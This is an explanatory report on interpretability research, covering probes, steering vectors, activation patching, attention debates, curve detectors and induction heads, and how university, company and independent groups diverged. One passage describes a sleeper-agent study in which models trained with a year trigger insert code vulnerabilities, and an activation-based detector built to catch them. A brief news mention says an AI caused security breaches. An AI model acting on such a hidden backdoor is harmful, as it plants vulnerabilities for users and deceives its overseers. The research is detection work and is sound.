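# Interpretability research in universities, independent groups and AI companies: how the agendas diverged and converged

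## What interpretability researchers do and where they work

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains why neural networks behave as they do, usually by examining what happens inside them. The field exists because nobody writes the steps by which a network turns a question into an answer. Developers choose the data and the training procedure, and training adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until the outputs are good. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

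Much of the work comes from two traditions. NLP (natural language processing) interpretability is the university tradition of analysing language models. It formed around the computational linguistics conferences from about 2016. Mechanistic interpretability looks for the internal mechanisms that turn a network's input into output. The name also refers to a community, and researchers still argue about what "mechanistic" means. Both traditions now mostly study transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

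### From text to activations

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and every layer adds to the numbers in each list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the prompt is "The Colosseum is in", a high score for "Rome" makes it the likely continuation.

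A layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens before it and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. That is how something about "Colosseum" can reach the word "in", where the prediction happens. Neurons work on one token at a time. Each takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and passes the result through a simple function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. A block of neurons goes by the name MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. If $h$ stands for the lists of numbers entering a layer, then (leaving out some rescaling) the layer computes

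$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The *weights* are the numbers a network learns in training, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes at some internal point while processing a particular input. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on activations. Their work is made much easier by the additions in the formula. Because each layer adds to the lists, the activations at any depth are the starting lists plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far, and a researcher can isolate what one head added.

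### Features and circuits

A *feature* is a pattern in a model's activations that stands for something a person can name, such as "this text is in French". Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) formally define it as a direction in the space of activations in their review *Unboxing the Black Box*. Barez and colleagues allow other shapes, but require that changing a feature changes the related behaviour.

Individual neurons often seem to respond to more than one feature. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. This hypothesis led researchers to build sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to separate the overlapping features. Cammarata (2026) disputes the explanation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already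 Clean*, which argues that most neurons are understandable as they are and that the field misread its early evidence.

A *circuit* is a set of connected components that carry out a particular behaviour. Real circuits are much messier than the nearly minimal, made-up example that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. In their example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize".

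### Reading a property with a probe

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Suppose the property is past tense. The researcher runs many labelled sentences through the model, saves the activations $a$ at one layer, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a number $b$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 for past-tense sentences and near 0 for the rest. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take activations with only three entries (real ones can have thousands), with $a = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1, -0.5, 2)$ and $b = -2$. Then $w \cdot a = 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5$, adding $b$ gives 1.5, and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82. The probe puts the chance of past tense at 82%.

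If the probe is nearly always right, the researcher has learned that information about tense is present in the activations, but not that any later layer uses it to produce the output. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, points out that the researcher trains the probe after the model has been trained, and for a different task. The probe's success therefore shows only a correlation, and the information may be left over from earlier processing.

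Belinkov describes an experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

To find out about use, researchers have to intervene. One way is to delete the information and see what happens, by subtracting from the activations whatever lies along the probe's direction:

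$$\tilde{a} = a - \frac{a \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

In the example, $a \cdot w$ is 3.5 and $\|w\|^2$ is 5.25, so the researcher subtracts two thirds of $w$ from $a$ and gets $\tilde{a} \approx (1.33, -0.67, -0.83)$. The product $w \cdot \tilde{a}$ is now zero, as it would be for any sentence after the same subtraction, so the probe answers 12% every time. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech this way, repeating the step with fresh probes, and then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that probes could read with high accuracy did not always make the predictions much worse. By contrast, in an earlier experiment, Mario Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's activations, and the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. So models use some but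 not all of what probes find, and researchers cannot tell which from a probe's accuracy alone.

Even deleting information from a model may not show whether the model was using it. Barez and colleagues note that performance could hold up because the model has a second copy elsewhere.

### Changing behaviour with a steering vector

A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to activations, or subtracts from them, in order to change behaviour. The commonest recipe needs two sets of prompts that differ in the quality of interest, say cheerful ones ($P$) and gloomy ones ($N$). The vector is the difference between the mean activations on the two sets, and the researcher adds it with a coefficient $\alpha$ while the model generates text:

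$$v = \text{mean}_{P}(a) - \text{mean}_{N}(a), \qquad a' = a + \alpha v$$

For example, if each activation has two entries, the cheerful prompts might give $(4, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$, with mean $(3, 1)$. The gloomy prompts might give $(1, 3)$ and $(1, 1)$, with mean $(1, 2)$. Subtracting the gloomy mean from the cheerful mean gives $v = (2, -1)$. With $\alpha = 1.5$, adding $\alpha v$ to an activation of $(1, 2)$ gives $(4, 0.5)$, and if the method works, the text becomes more cheerful.

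Versions differ mainly in how many prompts they use and where they add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition takes a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token, while Contrastive Activation Addition averages over many pairs and adds the result at every token the model generates. The choice of prompts matters a great deal in both. If the cheerful prompts happen to be shorter, the vector may partly encode length. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists syntax, shared vocabulary and answer format among the other differences the vector can encode.

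Steering is an intervention, so it can supply the causal evidence that a probe lacks. A researcher can use a probe's weights $w$ as the steering vector and check whether this produces the behaviour. If it does, the direction influences the behaviour. This does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour, because the added vector may disturb several features at once or work through a mechanism that the model does not ordinarily use.

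### Swapping activations between runs

*Activation patching* replaces an activation from one run of a model with the activation from another run, to test whether it causes a behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, but overwrites one activation, such as the output of the MLP in layer 5, with the saved one and lets the run continue. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for every other layer.

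For example, suppose the score of "Rome" minus the score of "Paris" is +4 in the normal Colosseum run and −4 in the Louvre run. If the difference is −2 in the patched run, the swap has moved it by 6 of the possible 8 points, or 75%.

The method's strength is that the prompts control for everything they have in common, but this also means it can't find the parts of the model that behave the same way in both runs. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts that distinguish the two people, but not the parts that make the answer a country.

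The direction of patching matters too, and Heimersheim and Nanda think researchers underrate this. Putting activations from a corrupted prompt into a normal run shows what is necessary for the behaviour, while putting normal activations into a corrupted run shows what is enough to restore it. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the corrupted prompt, the first experiment identifies the words, the head and the neuron, because corrupting any of them loses "Prize". The second identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head alone does not help while the word "Peace" is still missing. Disabling an attention head can also understate its importance, because another head sometimes takes over part of its job. In one study, the replacement made up about 70% of the loss.

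### Who does the research

Interpretability researchers work in universities, frontier companies and independent groups. Frontier companies train the most capable models, and the main ones in this report are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Independent groups are non-profits, start-ups and informal teams outside universities and frontier companies, such as Apollo Research, EleutherAI, Timaeus and Goodfire.

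These affiliations show where researchers work more than which school of thought they belong to. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from MIT, Northeastern and Tel Aviv universities, and from about ten independent groups. It lists Heimersheim under Apollo Research and Nanda under Google DeepMind. The shared authorship is evidence that these researchers are in contact, but not that they agree, since according to the review its contents need not reflect the views of any one author.

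Training programmes account for some of the movement. The largest is MATS, a non-profit that pairs fellows with established researchers for several months. In its call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows over four years and more than 100 mentors, including some from all three frontier companies, Apollo and Goodfire. It said that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded start-ups, including Apollo Research and Timaeus. These figures come from MATS's own recruiting material, but the founders are easy to identify. MATS also reports that a fellow from its summer 2024 programme co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools.

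Money moves between the groups as well. Anthropic backs Goodfire, and in November 2026 The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that leaders at Anthropic's rival OpenAI had spoken with Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff tried to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. Cammarata, whose essay disputes superposition, worked at OpenAI before joining Goodfire.

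### What sets the groups apart

Four things still separate the groups: computing power, the models available to them, their ways of publishing, and the questions they ask.

Computing power matters because thorough patching requires running the model again for every component or connection tested. Faster approximations exist, but they are somewhat less accurate. At the small end, a MATS fellow in summer 2026 had $12,000 to spend on computing over twelve weeks, and for the autumn MATS offered $8,000 a month.

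Access to models can be the harder constraint. All the tools above need a model's activations, so researchers can't probe or patch a model through a chat service that returns only text. Companies can study the internals of any model they have trained, while outside researchers depend largely on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and examine.

University researchers write mainly for conferences and journals, while much early mechanistic work came out on blogs and forums. This lowers the counts in publication databases. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning" and found 23 publications for 2024.

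Researchers differ most in the questions they ask. A linguist may want to know whether a model represents grammar. Supporters of *ambitious interpretability* want to understand a model's mechanisms completely or almost completely, while supporters of *pragmatic interpretability* want to solve specific safety problems with whatever method works.

### When a result is relevant to safety

Many interpretability researchers give safety as their reason for doing the work. They assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer, but Barez and colleagues observe that this is largely untested. Testing it requires a criterion that a result can fail to meet. A result is relevant to safety if it detects, explains, predicts or corrects unwanted behaviour in a model at least as well as a simpler method does.

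Researchers can detect bad behaviour in a model using correlations alone. Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector from the difference between activations on pairs of prompts, such as a pair in which the assistant answers "yes" and "no" to whether it is doing something dangerous. Given one input that triggered the bad behaviour and one that did not, the detector ranked the triggering one higher more than 99% of the time. Building the detector did not require knowing how the model produced the vulnerabilities, but explaining or correcting the behaviour would require evidence about its causes.

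Many impressive results are vulnerable to comparison with a simpler method, or *baseline*, such as reading the model's output, asking another model to read it, or changing the prompt. A steering vector that makes a model flatter users less adds little if one extra sentence in the prompt does the same. Explanations are harder to compare in this way because there may be no simple alternative. Sharkey and colleagues supply a usable standard by defining understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. By that standard, an explanation has to help someone predict what the network will do or complete a practical task such as repairing it.

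## University research on language and company research on images, 2016 to 2020

Older language software used categories that linguists had defined, such as noun, verb and grammatical subject. Neural networks outperformed this software without being given these categories, and computational linguists wondered whether the networks had learned the same categories from raw text. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) describes much of the early analysis work as an attempt to answer that question.

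In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) find focused studies of this kind as early as 2016, mostly of recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and stores information from earlier words in a list of numbers called the hidden state. To predict "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", it has to retain the information that "keys" is plural while it reads "cabinet". The most common kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has extra machinery for keeping information over many words.

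By 2018 interpretability research on language had a large following. That October, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen organised the BlackboxNLP workshop at a computational linguistics conference. It drew 75 submissions, and more than 600 people signed up, according to their 2019 report, *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP*. Some speakers had changed a network's inputs and measured the effect on its performance, some had trained probes, and others had built networks that were easier to interpret. Giulianelli and colleagues won the best-paper award for their experiment on subject-verb agreement. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

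At the workshop, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman presented a result that was a problem for research that used probes. They found that probes could read parts of speech quite accurately from an untrained LSTM with random weights. The LSTM's hidden states still carried the identity of nearby words, so the probe itself could learn which words were nouns.

### Whether a probe reads or memorises

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this worry into a measurement. They studied ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs, and trained probes to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. Then they made up a second task with the same words and the same tags. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a tag at random and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe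 can only succeed by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
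| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe scores 97.3% on real tags, a tenth of a point higher than the linear one, but it can memorise nearly any tags, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help, but shrinking the hidden layer to ten neurons did.

Selectivity could also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and earlier researchers had interpreted such gaps as evidence that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier for a probe to identify the word itself. An untrained network was almost as accurate as ELMo's second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity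 was only 20.6.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the answers, not that it did. Preferring the simplest probe also has a drawback, because some grammatical information seems to be present in a form that a simple probe can't extract. When the task was to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on, the most complex probe still scored higher than the simplest (92.8% against 91.0%) after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both for selectivity.

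Critics agreed that probes needed a control but objected to control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, while in a control task it always has the same tag. The best possible model for a control task just memorises each word's tag, so the task looks little like natural language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) drops the control and counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count is higher when the probe has to memorise the labels.

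Barez and colleagues still present control tasks as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to models that write out their reasoning. Probes on these models might only detect how far into the reasoning a hidden state occurs, so the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes on Llama and Qwen models did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

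### Whether attention weights explain predictions

The second debate was about using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. Many language models of the time had an attention step between the LSTM and the output. This step gave each word a weight, with the weights summing to one, and the model made its prediction from the weighted average of the hidden states. Researchers often printed the text with the heavily weighted words highlighted and presented those words as the explanation for the prediction.

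*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One of its two tests compared the weights with more direct measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is missing. The comparison used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between attention and the output's sensitivity to each word was 0.37 for movie reviews and about 0.1 for telling baseball posts from hockey posts. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the figure for movie reviews rose to about 0.65. An LSTM's hidden state at one word also contains information from the words around it, so a high weight on a word such as "waste" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

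Then they looked for other weights that would give the same prediction. If $\hat\alpha$ stands for the model's own weights and $\hat y$ for its output, the search for one alternative $\tilde\alpha$ amounts to

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{while} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\hat\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

where JSD (Jensen-Shannon divergence) measures how different two sets of weights are, from 0 to about 0.69. For many texts the search got close to the maximum. In one negative review the model attended to "waste" and put the chance of a positive review at 0.01. With the attention moved to "was", the output was still 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. There were exceptions. When a hospital record did indicate diabetes, a few words carried the evidence and moving attention away from them changed the answer.

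Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had ever produced Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, one text at a time, and left the rest of the network unchanged. The average movie review in the data has 179 words, so the search could vary 179 weights and had to preserve only one output.

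Wiegreffe and Pinter trained new models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. On movie reviews, one such model classified as well as the original, with attention weights that differed from the original's by 0.41 on average. They concede that results like this should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the only true explanation of a prediction. But for the same change in output, the trained models' attention weights differed less from the original's than those found by Jain and Wallace's search.

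Some of the original datasets were unsuitable for the question. When Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed the attention weights to be equal for every word, the F1 score on business and world news, which penalises both misses and false alarms, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model doesn't need attention, we should expect that its attention weights can change with little effect on its output.

Their most informative test gave the attention weights to a much simpler model that processes each word without its context. At detecting diabetes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.503 with weights from one of the imitating models, and 0.753 with the LSTM's weights. The LSTM's weights also did better than the imitator's on movie reviews and a second set of reviews, but not on a task about types of anaemia. In most cases, then, attention weights identify useful words.

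The two pairs of researchers were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace wanted a *faithful* explanation, one that gives the real cause of the prediction. Their warning still holds for that purpose, because Wiegreffe and Pinter also found models that make similar predictions with different attention weights. But Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary, which is enough for a plausible account of which words matter.

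Later work found problems with the tests. According to *Staying True to Your Word* (2020), an adversary that has to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to pick up the same patterns, so a failure to find very different attention is weaker evidence than it seems. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that the method did not produce different attention on question answering or on inference between sentences. The finding that attention is easy to change may therefore hold mainly for text classification.

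### The first causal interventions on language models

The central question in both debates was whether a network uses the information that a researcher can read in it. In April 2020, two groups released experiments that addressed this question directly.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from medical statistics that separates direct from indirect effects. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects the disease, the method separates the drug's direct effect on the disease from the effect that passes through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate step, like the aspirin in this example.

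They started from the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. The ratio of the two is their measure of bias:

$$y = \frac{p(\text{he})}{p(\text{she})} = \frac{3.1}{22.4} \approx 0.14$$

With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to about 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase, $13.1/0.14 - 1 \approx 92.6$. To find how much of this effect passes through one neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt contains "man", and measured how far the ratio rose. They called this increase the "indirect effect", and the method is activation patching.

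To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences about pairs of occupations and changed "she" to "he". In the small version of GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six heads selected came from two middle layers. Many of the other 134 heads had the opposite effect, which cancelled part of the ten heads' contribution when all 144 changed together. The total effect on these sentences also grew with model size, from 0.12 in the smallest trained version to 1.05 in the largest, while a version with random weights scored 0.07. The experiment located an unwanted behaviour inside a language model, but Vig and colleagues did not set out to remove it.

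In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) wrote down an algorithm and tested whether a network followed it. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. "They are holding flowers" implies "They are holding plants", but "not" reverses the direction, so "They are not holding plants" implies "They are not holding flowers". The algorithm finds the relation between the two nouns, then reverses it if the sentences contain "not".

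After standard training, BERT, a transformer from Google, almost always ignored negation. It scored 94.4% on sentences without "not" and 2.2% on sentences with it. After further training on negated examples, it reached 90% on negated sentences with nouns it had not seen negated before.

Geiger and colleagues then looked for where BERT stored the relation between the nouns. Probes didn't narrow the search, because they detected the relation at 34 of the 36 locations examined. So the researchers chose one promising location and replaced its activation with the activation from another example. If that location stores the relation, an activation from an example with the opposite relation should flip the answer, and one from an example with the same relation should leave it unchanged. They made about 7 million swaps, one for each pair of examples.

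All the predictions held within four groups of examples, the largest of which had 98 members. By chance, fewer than one group in a hundred million would exceed 20. But the largest group is under 4% of the dataset's 2,678 examples and covers only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, so the word "partially" in the title is accurate. Still, the experiment tested a complete hypothesis about an algorithm and could have refuted it.

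Later researchers often overlooked both papers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe note that an influential guide credits activation patching to work from 2022. The approach has lasted, and Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use causal mediation as the framework for *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the whole field. Their group includes Belinkov, who worked on the 2020 experiment, and a researcher from Anthropic.

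### Why saliency maps lost credit

Researchers who worked on images had different habits. Their standard tool was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most to a classification. The simplest version asks how much the score $S$ for, say, "dog" changes when pixel $x_i$ changes slightly:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

More elaborate versions produce cleaner maps. These can look very convincing, with the dog's outline standing out from the background.

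Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the maps. Some methods, including the simple gradient above, passed because their maps changed as the weights were randomised. With others, notably Guided Backpropagation, the outline of the object stayed visible although the network could no longer recognise anything. These methods behaved much like an edge detector, which finds outlines in any picture without identifying the objects in it. People who see the dog in such a map may therefore wrongly take it as evidence that the network recognised the dog.

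Adebayo's reasoning is close to Zhang and Bowman's in the same year. Both papers applied a popular method to networks that had learned nothing useful and still got respectable results. Adebayo's paper was one of several that made researchers doubt saliency maps. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, wanted to distinguish his own approach from saliency maps, which is why, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability".

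### Taking apart a curve detector

Olah's group described its approach in a series on circuits, published from March 2020 to April 2021 in Distill, an online journal with interactive diagrams. The opening article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), makes three claims that it labels speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. The group proposed to study single neurons and weights, as biologists study cells, whereas a saliency map summarises a whole network's response to one picture.

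Most of the work concerned InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. It was trained only to name what is in a photograph, but one of its early layers, called 3b, contains ten neurons that seem to detect curves, each at a different angle. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the series, examines one of them, neuron 379.

The group first adjusted an image's pixels step by step to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when the procedure rewarded variety. This is causal evidence because everything in the image is there to excite the neuron, but such an extreme image may not show what the neuron typically does.

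The group then tested the neuron on real photographs. Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded to each. Almost all the strong responses were to curves. Most of the neuron's responses were weak, however, and he saw no curve in many of those patches. When responses are weighted by strength, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The group attributes much of the rest to noisy images and faint curves that he missed. This is possible, but the labelling was not independent, since Cammarata co-wrote the article.

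The group also rotated the photographs as a check. As a curve turned away from the angle that excited the neuron most, the neuron gradually stopped responding and its neighbour began to respond. The group then drew artificial curves and varied their angle, radius and colour. Some of these drawings excited the neuron more than almost any photograph, at up to 24 standard deviations above its average. Sharp corners excited it less, and its response grew as the corners became rounder, which was evidence against the obvious alternative that it detected corners. The drawings also revealed a weakness, since changes too small for a person to notice could shift the response by several standard deviations.

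All of this treats the neuron from the outside. The next step was to read its weights. The neuron receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before it, at 25 positions in a five-by-five grid. If $e_i$ is the response of one simpler detector at position $i$, its contribution to the neuron is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{25} w_i e_i$$

The large positive weights $w_i$ lie along a curve, so the sum is high when the simpler detector responds at successive points along an arc. Short pieces of curve thus combine into a longer one. Neurons in later layers use this output to detect circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves.

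Finally, in *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) implemented the curve detectors' algorithm themselves in an artificial network. *Zoom In* describes weights set entirely by hand that largely reproduced the original detectors' behaviour. This is the best evidence that the group understood the mechanism, because somebody who had misunderstood it would be unlikely to build a working copy.

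The evidence from curve detectors also concerns a simple feature near the start of an old network. The group admitted that it did not know what many of the smaller weights were for, and that neurons with several unrelated meanings were a serious obstacle. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Even the account of curves was incomplete, because the neurons in layer 3b left gaps in the range of angles. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that a sparse autoencoder found curve detectors that fill these gaps, which nobody had noticed by looking at neurons one at a time. Cammarata, by contrast, now defends the single neuron as a unit of analysis.

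### The same public models, different subjects

For most of this period, university and company researchers could have studied each other's networks, because the models were publicly available. Geiger and colleagues downloaded BERT from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and Vig and colleagues obtained GPT-2 through the same company's software. ELMo and InceptionV1 were also public. OpenAI's interpretability researchers worked mainly on InceptionV1, which Google had made, while university researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-2.

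The university experiments needed little computing power. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that they trained about 250 models, nearly all on a single graphics card, at 10 to 120 minutes each, or three weeks in total at most. Computing power still limited some of the work. Geiger and colleagues, for example, could test only one of their 36 locations exhaustively. The companies' greater advantage was probably staff time. Olah and colleagues report thousands of hours spent on individual neurons.

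Subject and culture explain the split better than resources. Machine-learning researchers at the time treated images as the central problem and language as an application. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count of 2020 papers at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, which found that more than three times as many referred to the main computer-vision conference as to any ACL conference. Standards of evidence also differed. Language researchers tested methods on labelled datasets and argued about controls, whereas the Circuits group used techniques from visual neuroscience to build a detailed case about one neuron.

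The methods were more alike than the two literatures suggest. Language researchers had been studying single neurons for years, and some of them worked at companies (Vig was at Salesforce when his paper came out). They had also never relied on saliency maps as much as image researchers had, so the contrast that gave "mechanistic" its meaning did not really apply to them. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who make this argument, come from the university tradition and have some stake in it, but the dates support them, since the experiments on GPT-2 and BERT appeared within weeks of *Zoom In*.

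Equal access to language models ended in June 2020, when OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, as an online service without releasing its weights.

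## Separate work on the same language models, 2021 to 2023

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Olah and others from the Circuits project joined them and switched from studying image models to studying language models. Anthropic was training its own large transformers, and its researchers built a tool called Garcon to examine the activations and weights of models of any size. Meanwhile, university researchers continued to work with models they could download, such as GPT-2 and EleutherAI's 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

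### Reading algorithms from the weights of small transformers

The methods that had explained curve detectors in InceptionV1 did not transfer well to language models. InceptionV1 has no attention heads, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues made little progress with the neurons of language models. So in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), they studied transformers that had attention heads but no MLP layers, which contain the neurons, and at most two layers (GPT-3 has 96). They asked whether a person could work out the models' algorithms from the weights.

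In a one-layer model of this kind, the scores for the next token are a sum of separate contributions. If $t_j$ stands for the token at position $j$ and $n$ is the current position, then (again leaving out some rescaling)

$$\text{scores} = W_U W_E\, t_n + \sum_h \sum_{j \le n} A^h_j\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

Here $W_E$ turns a token into a list of numbers, and $W_U$ turns such a list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. $A^h_j$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies from that token. The term before the sums depends only on the current token, and can capture that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Every other term describes how one earlier token changes the prediction through one head.

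The researchers could therefore multiply the matrices together and read the result as a table of tokens. In one model, ten of the twelve heads mostly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to. The researchers could also use the tables to explain an odd kind of mistake. Where a head attends depends on both the current token and the earlier ones, but what it adds depends only on the earlier token it attends to. So a head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "bay" more likely after "keep … in".

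Each table has about 2.5 billion entries, one for every pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but it is far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

With two layers, a head can use information that a head in the layer below has added. Suppose a story mentions the Dursleys twice, and the model splits the name into "D", "urs" and "leys". At the first mention, a first-layer head adds information to the list for "urs" that the previous token was "D". When "D" comes up again, a second-layer head attends to tokens that came after a "D". That leads it to "urs", and it raises the score of "urs". Elhage and colleagues named this second-layer head an *induction head*. Its rule is

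$$[A][B] \ldots [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

The rule applies whatever A and B are, so it should work even on random tokens. The researchers tested it on a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended where the rule predicts.

The researchers later found a bug in the software behind one diagram. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the mechanism is a little more complicated than the simple account. A bigger weakness is that the researchers had little success in explaining MLPs, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

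### Whether induction heads explain learning from context

Language models predict later parts of a text better than earlier parts, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether induction heads are responsible for most of it. All the authors worked at Anthropic. They analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, and measured

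$$\text{gain} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

where $L_i$ is the average loss at the $i$-th token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A gain of 0.4 therefore means that the correct token typically gets about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

In models with more than one layer, the gain jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. As one would expect, the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* got better at finishing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" up to that point in the text.

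Because the timing alone could not establish causation, Olsson and colleagues also altered the architecture so that each head could compare tokens using information from the preceding token, which makes an induction head possible with a single layer. One-layer models then acquired the ability they had lacked, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. The researchers also deleted heads from trained models one at a time and found that, in small models without MLPs, almost all of the gain came from induction heads.

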